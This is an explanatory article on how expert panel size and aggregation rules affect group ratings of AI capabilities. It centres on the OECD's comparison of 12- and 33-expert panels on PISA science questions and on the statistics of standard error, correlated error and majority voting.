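# Do small and large expert panels judge AI capabilities differently, and how can this be tested?

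## Why experts are asked to rate AI, and how large the panels are

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect experts' judgements when direct measurement is missing or incomplete. In artificial intelligence, experts often give capability ratings, which state whether current AI can do a certain task or how confident they are that it can. An organiser gives a panel the same tasks to rate and combines their answers into a single figure, the group rating, for people who plan schooling, training or regulation. Panels that judge or forecast AI range from about ten people to several thousand. Larger panels cost far more, and it is not obvious that they give a different answer.

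The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, set up the AI and the Future of Skills project to compare AI with human skills. Developers often test AI systems on benchmarks (standard sets of problems with a scoring rule), but Baret, Révai and colleagues explain in their account of the project why it asked experts instead. Benchmarks often measure performance on specific, narrow tasks, and when the project began, nobody had grouped them into broad areas that a ministry could use. Some important human skills had no benchmark, and many benchmarks had no human score for comparison. The results were also scattered through a technical literature that changes quickly. So the OECD took tests designed for people and asked computer scientists how AI would do on them. It started in 2016 with its Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, and later used PISA, its international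 test of school pupils.

The experts in the project kept citing benchmark results as grounds for their ratings, so the OECD team reasonably asked why it should not use those results directly. It has since moved a good way in that direction. The OECD developed its AI Capability Indicators over five years with more than 50 experts, and they cover nine human abilities. The experts' work on these indicators is more about choosing and interpreting measures than rating single test questions. But somebody still has to judge what a narrow result implies for a broader task, and some domains have no results to start from.

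### From individual ratings to a group rating

In an invented example, pupils taking a school science test see a graph of the temperature inside and outside a greenhouse over one day. They must explain in two sentences why the inside stays warmer after sunset. Five experts each state how confident they are, from 0 to 100%, that current AI could answer correctly. Their answers are 0, 10, 60, 70 and 80%.

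The aggregation rule turns these five ratings into one. The mean is 44%, while the median, the middle rating, is 60%. A majority vote converts each rating into a yes or a no at some threshold, say 50%, and the group's answer is yes because three of the five experts say yes. The OECD team also used a stricter rule that requires two-thirds of the experts to agree, which three out of five does not meet. Policy readers will conclude that AI probably can't answer the question if they see the mean, but that it probably can if they see the median.

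Now suppose the expert who said 60 thinks again and says 40.

| Aggregation rule | Ratings 0, 10, 60, 70, 80 | Ratings 0, 10, 40, 70, 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44% | 40% |
| Median | 60% | 40% |
| Simple majority | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds majority | No verdict | No verdict |

Only one expert's rating has changed, by 20 points. The mean falls by 4 points, while the median falls by the full 20 and the vote flips. If the expert at 0 had moved to 20 instead, the mean would have risen by 4 points and the other rules would have given the same results as before. "Don't know" answers add a complication. If a sixth expert gives one, three yes votes out of six are no longer a majority, unless the analyst leaves her out of the count. Choices like these need to be the same for both panels before their group ratings are compared.

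With real data, the choice of rule for combining answers can change the result greatly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 edition of a survey of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who were asked for the probability of this within 50 years gave a mean of about 25% and a median of 10%. Others were asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach 50%. Their median was 70 years, but their mean was about 784,000 years, because respondents could enter any number and a few gave enormous ones.

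Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He is much more confident that analysts should show the range of opinion beside the group figure. In his combined analysis of the task and occupation questions, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, while the middle half of the experts' estimates range from 1% to 60%.

### Discussion and averaging

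The mathematical approach to elicitation averages experts' separate answers. The experts don't have to meet, so the organiser can include as many as will reply, and the method works well for long lists of questions. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they give someone who has never worked on computer vision the same say about a diagram as a specialist. The organiser can instead test the experts first on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Baret and colleagues point out that valid weights are hard to obtain and that experts may dislike the exercise.

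In the behavioural approach, a small group talks until it reaches a common view, usually with a facilitator. The case for this is strong in AI because knowledge is so unevenly spread. If one member has read about a system that already does the task, she can describe it and the others can take it into account. Members can also defer to whoever knows the subject best, which informally gives that person's judgment more weight. But a forceful member may sway the rest, or the group may become more extreme or more confident than its members were at the start. The approach also doesn't scale, because three hundred people can't discuss a test question together the way a dozen can.

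The Delphi method falls between the two. In its classical form, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. The organiser repeats the cycle until opinion settles. Studies that use the name vary a good deal. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026) describes a Delphi study for the UK government that began with 22 interviews, followed by a survey of the experts. It covered the skills people will need rather than what AI can do. The OECD used a modified Delphi in which experts gave individual ratings, received feedback and held a group discussion in a three-hour online meeting, and could then revise their ratings.

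The last step did not work, because experts said in the meetings how they would change their ratings but did not go back to the survey to change them. Baret and colleagues suspect this was because the meeting had already given the experts a chance to correct themselves and the questionnaire was long. The panels' ratings are therefore in effect those from before the discussion, and what the discussion added is recorded only in a qualitative summary. The ratings and the discussion can differ. In the 2021 study of the adult test, the ratings showed disagreement about numeracy questions on which the same experts broadly agreed in their written reasons and in the meeting. Crediting small panels with the benefits of discussion therefore requires checking whether the discussion changed the ratings.

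### Rating current AI and forecasting future AI

The OECD panels mostly rated the AI that existed at the time. Other well-known panels forecast what AI will do by 2030, or when it will pass some milestone. These are different tasks, although people often describe both as "what experts think about AI", and a finding about panel size in one may not apply to the other.

A capability rating is about something that is, in principle, knowable now, which is partly why Baret and colleagues wanted consensus. If two computer scientists disagree about whether existing techniques can answer a reading question, at least one of them lacks information, or they have understood the task differently. Two people making a forecast may know all the same facts and still reasonably differ.

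Rating "current" AI can also require imagination. In its 2016 pilot, the OECD told experts to imagine a team with one year and USD 1 million to build a system for the test from existing techniques. The 2021 panel received the same instruction, and some members thought the budget was unrealistic. Some rated a system that only had to answer the given questions, while others treated those questions as samples of a broad ability. Experts who agreed about the technology could therefore give different ratings. For later studies, the OECD wrote fuller instructions with example questions. These helped, but experts still had to clear up misunderstandings in the group discussions.

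Ratings of current AI also go out of date. The OECD finalised the ratings in its Capability Indicators in November 2024, and they describe the systems of that time. So two panels that rate "current AI" a year apart are rating different systems.

### The panels in use

The table compares the OECD's rating panels with two large forecasting efforts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and the AI Impacts survey. The Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP since June 2025. The AI Impacts survey went out in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

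| Panel | Year | Size | Method | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD pilot | 2016 | Core group of 10–15 | Two-day facilitated discussion | Rate AI on an adult skills test (PIAAC) |
| OECD follow-up | 2021 | Core group of 10–15 | Modified Delphi | Rate AI on the same test |
| OECD core panel | 2022 | 12 | Modified Delphi | Rate AI on PISA science questions |
| OECD new respondents | 2022 | 33 | Online survey | Rate AI on PISA science questions |
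| AI Impacts | 2023 | Thousands | One survey, separate answers | Forecast when AI will reach milestones |
| LEAP, second wave | 2025 | 277 experts | Repeated surveys, separate answers | Forecast AI's role in science and medicine |

The table omits the more than 50 experts behind the OECD's Capability Indicators because that figure counts collaborators over five years, not members of a panel who all rate the same questions.

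LEAP is the most elaborate of these. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The Institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who predicted accurately in earlier tournaments. Panellists answer individually once a month and spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. On many questions they give a central forecast, a figure they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a figure they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The Institute usually reports the median expert's central forecast. When people divide 100% among several scenarios, it reports the mean instead, because the medians would not add up to 100%.

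Those three figures let Murphy and colleagues separate individual experts' own uncertainty from disagreement between experts, which a single answer combines. Across the questions that allowed this, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation in forecasts and disagreement for 51%. Disagreement makes the choice of panel members matter, and it is large even among people the Institute chose with care.

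The size of such a panel also depends on who is counted. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, about four-fifths of the 339. A combined 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The relevant size for comparing panels is the number of people who answered the question being compared.

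AI Impacts instead surveys a broad population of AI researchers, and its report on the 2023 edition is titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Half of them receive fixed years and supply the probabilities, and the other half receive fixed probabilities and supply the years. Adamczewski notes that the fixed-years version produces systematically later forecasts, and the gap is large. More respondents would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not remove it. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias and anchoring among the other weaknesses of expert surveys, and adding respondents does not fix those either.

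Larger panels cover a wider range of expertise and backgrounds. A specialist in language systems may not know the latest results in computer vision and may underrate AI on a question that includes a picture. A panel of ten may include one vision specialist or none. A large panel should have several, along with people from countries, employers and schools of thought that a small one would miss.

Such coverage is expensive, though. To get 33 completed surveys in 2022, the OECD team contacted about 170 computer scientists and also recruited graduate students. It found that money was the most effective incentive. Baret and colleagues doubt that anyone could repeat a survey on that scale every few years. Even the small panels took more time and money than expected, but the members of a small panel can at least meet, compare references and find out when they have read the same question differently.

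A policy body with a fixed budget therefore needs to know whether adding experts would change the group rating enough to matter. If not, it can keep a dozen experts and spend the savings on better instructions and more discussion. A large change would mean that a small panel's rating depends too much on who happened to accept the invitation. The OECD tested this directly in 2022 by giving the same science questions to its 12 core experts and to the 33 newcomers.

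## The OECD's comparison of 12 and 33 experts

The OECD used 20 publicly released PISA science questions for its comparison. Most are text, though some include an image, graph or table, and pupils either pick an answer or write their own. PISA grades its questions from Level 1 to Level 6, depending on how many pupils get them right. Pupils may only need to recall a simple fact at Levels 1 and 2, but at Levels 5 and 6 they may have to explain something with a conceptual model or work out which hypothesis a study tests.

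According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), each expert first outlined a single AI system that could take the whole test using existing techniques. For every question, the expert then answered "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" and gave written reasons. The OECD added the outline because experts in its earlier studies had imagined systems of different scope, and those who imagined narrow tools generally gave higher ratings.

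The OECD started with the 12 core experts, who had already taken part in its ratings of AI on the adult skills test. They received the science questions in advance, rated them in an online survey and then met online to discuss the results. Afterwards the OECD looked for a much larger group to answer the survey without meeting. Finding these people took a great deal of work, although the OECD had expected this approach to be quicker and cheaper than a panel with meetings.

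### Finding 33 experts

Baret and colleagues report that the core experts recommended 119 experienced computer scientists, and that the OECD team found another 51 by going through research laboratories' websites and lists of conference participants. The team also recruited graduate students.

| Group | Contacted | Interested | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, recommended by core experts | 119 | 34 | 13 |
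| Experienced, found by the OECD team | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 189 | 63 | 33 |

The 19 students make the response look better than it was, because they volunteered through a form sent to university forums and to the core experts, and nobody knows how many others saw it. Among the experienced experts, 44 of 170 showed interest (26%) and only 18 finished (11%). Most of those who dropped out said they lacked the time or the interest. Baret and colleagues say that people working in industry are often uncomfortable with such a survey because they have to protect business secrets. This leaves a gap in a panel on AI, since companies build many of the systems in question.

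The team also tested incentives by randomly dividing the 44 interested experts into four groups of 11. One group was offered EUR 800 for completing the survey, another was offered co-authorship of a future report, a third was offered both, and the last was offered neither. The combined offer worked best. More than half of the experts offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship (at most two people). The students were each offered EUR 250, and most of them finished. Yet respondents most often said they took part because they were interested in the assessment and its questions.

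The fees were fairly modest. The total for the 33 experts would have been about EUR 18,000 even if all 18 experienced experts had earned the full EUR 800, and some did not. Staff time probably cost more. The team had to find experts across the relevant parts of computer science, write to them in stages and offer calls to explain the project, and it would have to repeat much of this for every new round.

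### The two sets of ratings

For both panels, the OECD took the mean of the experts' ratings on each question and then averaged these means across the questions. The aggregation rule therefore cannot explain any difference between the panels.

| Question difficulty | Core panel (12) | New respondents (33) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1–2) | 78% | 73% | 5 points |
| Medium (Levels 3–4) | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
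| Hard (Levels 5–6) | 56% | 45% | 11 points |

Both panels were more confident that AI could answer easy science questions than hard ones. But the new respondents were less confident than the core panel at every level of difficulty, and the gap widened as the questions got harder. On the hard questions, the core panel's rating was above 50% and the new respondents' rating was below it. A ministry that used 50% as its cutoff would therefore decide whether AI could probably answer a hard question based on which panel it consulted.

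The three gaps, all in the same direction, are closer to one piece of evidence than three, because the same people rated all the questions and an expert who is generally pessimistic about AI lowers the panel's rating at every level. In a panel of 12, replacing one member with someone who rates everything 60 points lower reduces the group rating by 5 points, which is the whole gap on the easy questions. Closing the gap on the hard questions would take two replacements, each rating 66 points lower.

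Differences that large between two experts are unusual but possible. The OECD measured expert spread, the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings of AI. The spread was 14.5 to 17.3 points in its literacy and science assessments, and the OECD found similar variability in the two science panels. The gaps between the panels are smaller than the usual differences between individual experts. This doesn't settle whether the gaps are due to chance, because an average of 12 or 33 people varies much less than one person's rating. The OECD gave no margin of error for the six figures, so testing for chance needs a separate statistical analysis.

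### Why the OECD decided against more experts

The OECD concluded that the two panels had produced similar results and that more experts "do not add value", because the averages were close and the larger group disagreed about as much as the core panel did. It was also somewhat reassured that GPT-3.5, a language model of the time, correctly answered most of the questions that the experts had rated highly. Recruiting experts had been difficult, and money had been important in getting them to finish. The OECD decided to rely on small groups of experts it already knew, and said the study had confirmed that this approach was robust.

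The practical argument for a smaller panel is good even if its ratings aren't identical to a larger panel's. An organisation that wants new ratings every few years may reasonably accept a slightly worse panel that it can assemble, since a difference of a few points in mean confidence may not justify months of recruitment.

The argument from similarity is weaker. Baret and colleagues list among the project's aims to test whether a small and a large group would give "substantively different results", but they do not say how large a difference would be substantive. Without a limit set in advance, readers can disagree about whether results 11 points apart are similar. The claim that the extra experts added no value also seems too strong. They showed that people outside the OECD's usual circle had less confidence in AI than its own panel did, especially on hard questions, which the OECD could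 not have learned from the 12.

The OECD presented the result as a comparison between two approaches, not purely as a test of panel size. One approach uses a small group that knows the project and discusses its ratings, and the other uses a larger group of people who answer alone. Anyone choosing between the two can use the result directly, but it is much harder to say what effect the number of experts had.

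### What differed besides size

A confound is anything other than size that differs between the panels and could explain a difference in their ratings. This study has several.

| | Core panel | New respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Established researchers | 18 experienced experts and 15 graduate students |
| Acquaintance with the project | Had rated AI on the adult skills test | New to the project |
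| Materials | Questions sent in advance | No questions in advance; a description of the test at the start of the survey |
| Discussion | Online meeting after the survey | No contact with other respondents |
| Response scale | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, or "Don't know" | Any figure from 0 to 100% |

The core panel's meeting about the science questions is the easiest of these to rule out. Baret and colleagues report that no expert changed a rating after the discussion, so the meeting cannot have raised the core panel's figures of 78, 62 and 56%.

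Earlier contact among the core experts may also have contributed to the difference. In the study of the adult skills test, they had discussed at length what sort of AI system to imagine. Experts in that study had also proposed changes to the instructions, which the OECD adopted. The newcomers read the revised instructions without that background. If more of them pictured a general system that had to handle any science question, their ratings would tend to be lower, perhaps most of all on the hard questions. This would fit the widening gap, though there is no direct evidence that it happened. Core experts may also have exchanged information before they finished rating. In the 2021 study they could e-mail the group at any time, and the OECD says it started the science study by replicating that approach.

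The response scale probably mattered less. A newcomer who was 60% confident could enter 60, while a core expert had to choose 50 or 75. Much of this rounding should cancel out over 20 questions. It might not at the ends of the scale, where core experts may have rounded 90% up to 100 and 10% down to 0. But that would raise the core panel's ratings on easy questions and lower them on hard ones, making the gap widest on the easy questions, whereas it is actually widest on the hard ones.

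It is hard to guess how seniority would affect the ratings. Graduate students may use the newest models more than their professors do, or they may know less about fields outside their own thesis. They made up 45% of the larger group, so even a moderate difference between their ratings and those of the experienced experts would show up in the average. The OECD did not report the two groups' ratings separately. This breakdown would have been one of the most useful results to publish, because if the 18 experienced newcomers had matched the core panel, the students would account for the gap.

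The newcomers answered after the core panel, in a year when language models were improving quickly, which should, if anything, have made them more confident. They were less confident, so the delay may have hidden part of the gap between the two groups.

Recruitment may also have made the panels more alike. The core experts had recommended 13 of the 18 experienced newcomers and helped to reach the students. People usually recommend colleagues whose work they know, and those colleagues may share their views about AI. The OECD chapter on the study lists 37 co-authors from outside the organisation, 12 of them affiliated with the Universitat Politècnica de València. This is not a list of the 33 respondents, so it is only weak evidence that the larger group was less varied than its size implies.

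Some of these confounds could have created the gap, while others could have hidden a larger one. We therefore can't determine from this study how much of the gap is due to panel size, or conclude from the similarity it found that panel size makes no difference.

### Similar totals from 11 and 4 experts

The project also had two panels of different sizes rate AI on numeracy, but their similar results should be interpreted with caution. In December 2021, 11 experts rated AI on the 56 numeracy questions in the adult skills test. Their ratings diverged so much that the OECD asked four specialists in AI and mathematical reasoning to rate the same questions in September 2022. This time, the OECD used a majority vote, counting AI as able to answer a question if most of the experts who gave a clear answer said yes. The two panels produced similar totals, and the combined study estimated that AI could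 answer about two-thirds of the questions.

The OECD took the similar totals as a sign that neither the revised instructions nor the specialists' knowledge had much effect on the group ratings. The votes behind the totals make this hard to accept. Of the first 11 experts, five rated AI negatively on almost every question and four were mostly positive, so the other two decided many of the results. AI passed by six votes to five if both said yes, and failed by the same margin if one said no. The four specialists were also divided, with one negative almost throughout, one mostly negative and two in between. The OECD acknowledges that majorities often depended on a single vote and that the resulting conclusions were arbitrary.

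The share of numeracy questions that AI could answer, according to the majority of experts, was 16 percentage points lower than in the 2016 pilot at Level 3 and 35 points lower at Level 4 and above. The ratings changed because the experts split into two camps, surely not because AI had become that much worse at numeracy in five years.

The expert spread was 35.1 points among the 11 experts and 24.0 among the four, both well above the figures for literacy and science. The 11 disagreed despite being fairly confident. Only 18% of the questions in this assessment drew "Maybe", "Don't know" or similarly uncertain ratings from a sizeable minority of the panel, compared with between 39 and 54% in the other assessments.

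Much of the first panel's disagreement arose because the numeracy test mixes graphs, tables, maps and images, and it was unclear how many of these a single system had to handle. The new instructions cleared that up for the four specialists, but they then used different timeframes. The specialists with the highest ratings thought an engineering team could build a suitable system within a year. The one with the lowest ratings judged the systems that existed at the time, but he agreed that AI would probably get there within a year, so they hardly disagreed about AI itself. With 30 more specialists, one person would have been less likely to decide the vote, but the result would still have depended on how many of them interpreted the instructions each way.

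The two numeracy panels also differed in much more than size. The second panel had specialist knowledge and clearer instructions. The OECD had replaced the imagined system's USD 1 million budget limit with the budget of a major commercial project, and it now allowed experts to assume some conversion of awkward question formats. AI had also advanced for another nine months. Several of these changes should have raised the ratings, so the totals may be similar only because different influences cancelled out.

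The science study used means, so no single vote could reverse its results. But the averages for easy, medium and hard questions could hide disagreements on particular questions. If the core panel was 20 points higher on one question and the newcomers were 20 points higher on another, the differences would cancel out in the average. Comparing the panels question by question would reveal such disagreements.

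### The indicators and the planned survey

The OECD kept to its decision to work with smaller groups and relied more on benchmarks and other direct tests of AI. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), it rated AI on nine scales of human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, according to the chapter on method, *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved up to performance that simulates every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably.

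Another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024, some covering the whole framework and others only the scales in their own field. The OECD asked them to assess the scales, not to produce a second set of ratings, so the groups of 30 and 25 do not provide another comparison between panels. The indicators still rest partly on expert judgement, because social interaction and creativity lack formal tests and the experts had to estimate what AI could do at the higher levels of several scales. It would be most useful to know whether a different panel would agree on these ratings.

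The OECD also planned a regular expert survey to cover abilities that public benchmarks do not yet measure. The survey was modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago, and experts would review key statements about AI every month. The OECD intended to recruit the experts in 2025 and launch the survey in 2026, but it did not say how many it wanted. In 2023, the project had doubted whether it could repeat a large survey even every few years. However, reviewing a handful of statements a month would be far less work for an expert than answering 20 test questions with written reasons, if the surveys are that short.

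The OECD does not appear to have launched the survey by June 2026. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was online by February, gives the project two priorities for the year: keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to job tasks and skills. The project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed publications up to late May but no expert survey. The work on jobs has gone ahead, and the working paper *The OECD AI exposure measure* uses the indicators to estimate how close AI is to the abilities that different occupations need. The OECD may just be late with the survey, since it has not announced on either page that it has dropped the plan.

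## How the number of experts affects a group rating

The OECD's two science panels differed in too many ways for a comparison of their ratings to isolate the effect of panel size. That effect is easier to see by imagining two random panels from the same field, one larger than the other, whose members get the same instructions and answer separately. The larger panel's group rating will contain less random error, but just as much of any error that the whole field shares. If the panels vote, the larger one is more likely to give the answer that most of the field would give, even when most of the field is wrong. The larger panel is also more likely to include someone who knows about a system that the others have missed.

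### Random error

Some experts are more generous to AI than their colleagues and others are stricter. In a random panel these differences partly cancel out. The standard error measures how far the group rating will typically be from the one the whole field would give. For a mean,

standard error = expert spread ÷ √n

where n is the number of experts. With an expert spread of 15 points, about what the OECD found in science, the standard error is 4.3 points for 12 experts and 2.6 points for 33. About 95% of panels of 12 would come within 8.5 points of the field's own mean, and about 95% of panels of 33 would come within 5.1.

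The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of experts, so each extra expert reduces it less than the one before. Going from 3 experts to 12 halves the standard error, from 8.7 points to 4.3, but halving it again requires 48 experts.

Random error is as likely to raise a panel's mean as to lower it, so size alone gives no reason to expect a larger panel to be less confident in AI, as the OECD's 33 newcomers were. Two panels will still usually differ, because each has its own error. For panels of 12 and 33, the standard error of the gap between their means is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 5 points. A gap of 5 points would therefore be ordinary, and about one pair of panels in twenty would differ by more than 10 points.

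Asking more questions does not make up for having few experts. Twelve experts produce 240 ratings on 20 questions and 480 on 40, but an expert who is pessimistic about the first 20 would probably be just as pessimistic about the next 20.

To see how much this matters, we can split the variance of the ratings (the square of their standard deviation) into three parts. The expert part, E, reflects how generous each person is in general. The question part, Q, reflects how easy each question is for AI. The expert-by-question part, I, covers everything particular to one person's answer to one question, such as having read a paper about that kind of diagram, or simply being careless. If both panels rate the same questions, Q affects them equally and drops out of the comparison. For n experts and k questions, this leaves

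variance of the group rating = E/n + I/(n × k)

Asking more questions reduces only the second term. In an invented example with E = 180 and I = 900, experts typically differ from the field by 13 points in how generously they rate overall, and by another 30 points on any particular question. Over 20 questions, the expert spread is √(180 + 900/20), or 15 points.

| Questions rated | Standard error, 12 experts | Standard error, 33 experts |
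|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 5.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 4.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 80 | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| No limit | 3.9 points | 2.3 points |

Sixty more questions would take up a lot of the 12 experts' time and reduce their standard error by only 0.3 points. An analyst who treated the 240 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.1 points, half the true figure. The table also shows that a panel of 12 can be large enough to estimate the average over a whole test but too small for a single question. A ministry that wants to know about particular tasks therefore has more to gain from a larger panel.

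Exam boards have long had a similar problem. *Insights into the Angoff method* describes a method in which judges estimate what proportion of barely competent candidates would answer each question correctly. The board adds up each judge's estimates and averages the totals to set the pass mark. The OECD gave its experts a very similar task, with AI in place of the candidates.

A study of the Korean medical licensing exam, *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute*, split up the variance in this way for 15 panellists and 360 questions. It also grouped the panellists into four specialties to account for differences between specialties as well as between people. Studies of AI panels could group experts by field in the same way, since robotics researchers may well be stricter as a group than people who work on language models.

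Exam boards disagree on how many judges to use. *Standard setting*, a comparison of two ways to set a pass mark, lists recommendations of 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and 5 to 30. *Angoff anchor statements* cites simulations in which pass marks were most precise with 15 judges, a mixture of experts and non-experts. Adding more judges shouldn't increase random error, so the simulations presumably found little to gain beyond 15. Most of these recommendations are closer to the OECD's 12 experts than to its 33.

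### Shared error

The standard error estimates how far a panel's average rating is likely to be from the average of its whole field, but the field's average may itself be wrong. If most AI researchers have seen the same impressive demonstration and not the failures that followed, their ratings will tend to be too high, and adding more researchers to the panel won't correct the error.

Let s be the typical size of one expert's error, measured from the truth, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two experts. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. Then

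variance of the panel's error = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first stays where it is. The effective number of experts is how many fully independent experts would give the same precision:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

| Error correlation (r) | 12 experts are worth | 33 experts are worth | Most that any panel is worth |
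|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 33 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Even at a correlation of 0.2, the 21 extra experts in the larger panel add less information than one independent expert would.

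The expert spread doesn't include shared error, because a mistake that everyone makes doesn't cause disagreement. With a spread of 15 points and r at 0.2, the shared error would typically be 7.5 points. The total error would then be about 8.7 points for a panel of 12 and 7.9 for a panel of 33, instead of the 4.3 and 2.6 calculated from the spread alone. Most mathematical methods of combining judgements assume that the experts are independent, according to *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017). When the experts aren't independent, these methods give a margin of error that is too small.

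An error shared by all the experts does not affect a comparison of panels, because it moves both group ratings by the same amount. If panels of 12 and 33 experts from the same field agree closely, that is good evidence that the smaller panel represents the field, but no evidence that the field's ratings are correct.

r is hard to estimate for ratings of AI. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects some high correlations from other fields. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine had an average correlation of 0.60 when they forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 in studies of medical experts, and 0.82 to 0.97 in studies of economic models and sports forecasts. But these are correlations between the experts' judgements, not between their errors. Two excellent forecasters will agree simply because both are usually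 right, so the correlation between their errors may be much lower.

We need questions with known answers to measure experts' errors. Cooke and Kallen examined expert studies from Delft University of Technology. They noted whether each expert's estimate was above or below the true value, then checked which experts tended to miss in the same direction. In one case, every expert's errors were positively correlated with the others'. An organiser could do the same with ratings of AI, but would first have to run real systems on some of the questions to get the true values.

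Broomell and Budescu also built a model of why experts agree. In the model, each expert's opinion is a weighted combination of several pieces of evidence, plus some random noise. Opinions become more alike when the pieces of evidence point the same way, when all the experts have more of them, and when experts give them similar weights. So sending a whole panel the same long briefing may make its members better informed but less independent. Noise makes opinions less alike, so a low correlation between experts' opinions may show only that the experts were careless.

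Choosing experts with different sources of knowledge can therefore help more than adding experts. Broomell and Budescu reproduce a formula by Hogarth (1978) that predicts how well a panel's mean will track the truth:

panel's correlation with the truth = √n × v ÷ √[1 + (n − 1) × c]

Here v is the average expert's correlation with the truth, and c is the average correlation between two experts' judgements. Suppose v is 0.5 and c is 0.6. The average rating from a panel of 12 then has a correlation of 0.63 with the truth, and a panel of 33 raises this to 0.64. If 12 equally good experts had learned about AI in more varied ways, so that c was 0.4, the correlation would be 0.75. Asking current members to suggest new ones, as the OECD largely did, is likely to produce a high c.

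*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* finds that averaging several experts' estimates generally improves accuracy much more than asking one expert for the same estimate in several ways, though adding more experts or more methods has diminishing returns.

### Majority votes

A vote ignores how confident the experts are, which makes panel size more important on questions where opinion is divided. Suppose that 60% of a field would say AI can answer a question. A random panel of 11 returns yes if at least six members say yes, so we add up the chances of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 yes votes:

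P(panel says yes) = Σ C(11, i) × 0.6ⁱ × 0.4¹¹⁻ⁱ, for i from 6 to 11

where C(11, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of 11. The answer is about 75%. For a panel of 33, which needs 17 yes votes, it is 88%.

If 60% of a field would answer yes to a question, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of 11 would answer no about a quarter of the time, and two such panels would disagree with each other 37% of the time. For this reason alone, the OECD's thin majorities on numeracy could easily have been reversed with different experts. But if 90% of the field would answer yes, the majority of a panel of 11 would answer no only about three times in 10,000.

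Whether the majority of a larger group is more often correct depends on the question. Kao and Couzin (2014) trace the classic result to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that when people vote independently between two options, and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If only 40% of experts would answer correctly, the majority is right 25% of the time on a panel of 11 and 12% of the time on a panel of 33.

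Real panels face a mix of easy questions and questions that most experts get wrong, and they usually can't tell which is which. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2018) show in *Smaller crowds outperform larger crowds and individuals in realistic task conditions* that a medium-sized group can do best overall on such a mix. Extra members add little on the easy questions, where even a few experts are nearly always right, but they keep making the result worse on the others.

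In her lecture *Social learning strategies* (2017), Galesic estimates how often individuals are right in several fields, including 86% of the time on easy general knowledge questions and 38% on difficult ones. The table applies these figures to an invented test with 12 easy and 8 difficult questions.

| Panel size | Majority right on an easy question | Majority right on a difficult question | Expected correct out of 20 |
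|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 38% | 13.4 |
| 5 | 98% | 28% | 14.0 |
| 11 | Over 99% | 20% | 13.6 |
| 33 | Over 99% | 8% | 12.6 |

The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, explains that a small group is a noisy sample of the experts in its field and can be right by chance when most of those experts are wrong. According to its account of the study, the best group size is around five to seven.

This effect is real, but it isn't a strong reason to keep an AI panel small. Small panels gain an advantage only through luck on the difficult questions, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are. The size of the advantage also depends on how many difficult questions there are. With 18 easy questions and 2 difficult ones, panels of 5, 11 and 33 would all get about 18 right. "Difficult" here means that most experts are wrong, not that pupils would find the question hard. For example, experts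 may correctly agree that AI can't yet solve a very hard science problem.

The result applies only to votes between options. Galesic says in the same lecture that when a group estimates a quantity by averaging, a larger group has a smaller error as long as its members are diverse. So her result is not a reason to avoid a larger panel in the OECD's science study, which averaged the experts' ratings.

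Kao and Couzin reached a similar conclusion in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, using two simple models of groups that choose using several cues, some of which reach many members at once. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments they modelled. In the others, it peaked at a finite and often small group size. A large group tends to vote according to the information that everybody has, so what individuals have noticed separately has little effect. A small group is more likely to go against the common information by chance, which helps if that information is misleading. For an AI panel, the common information might be a well-publicised benchmark score.

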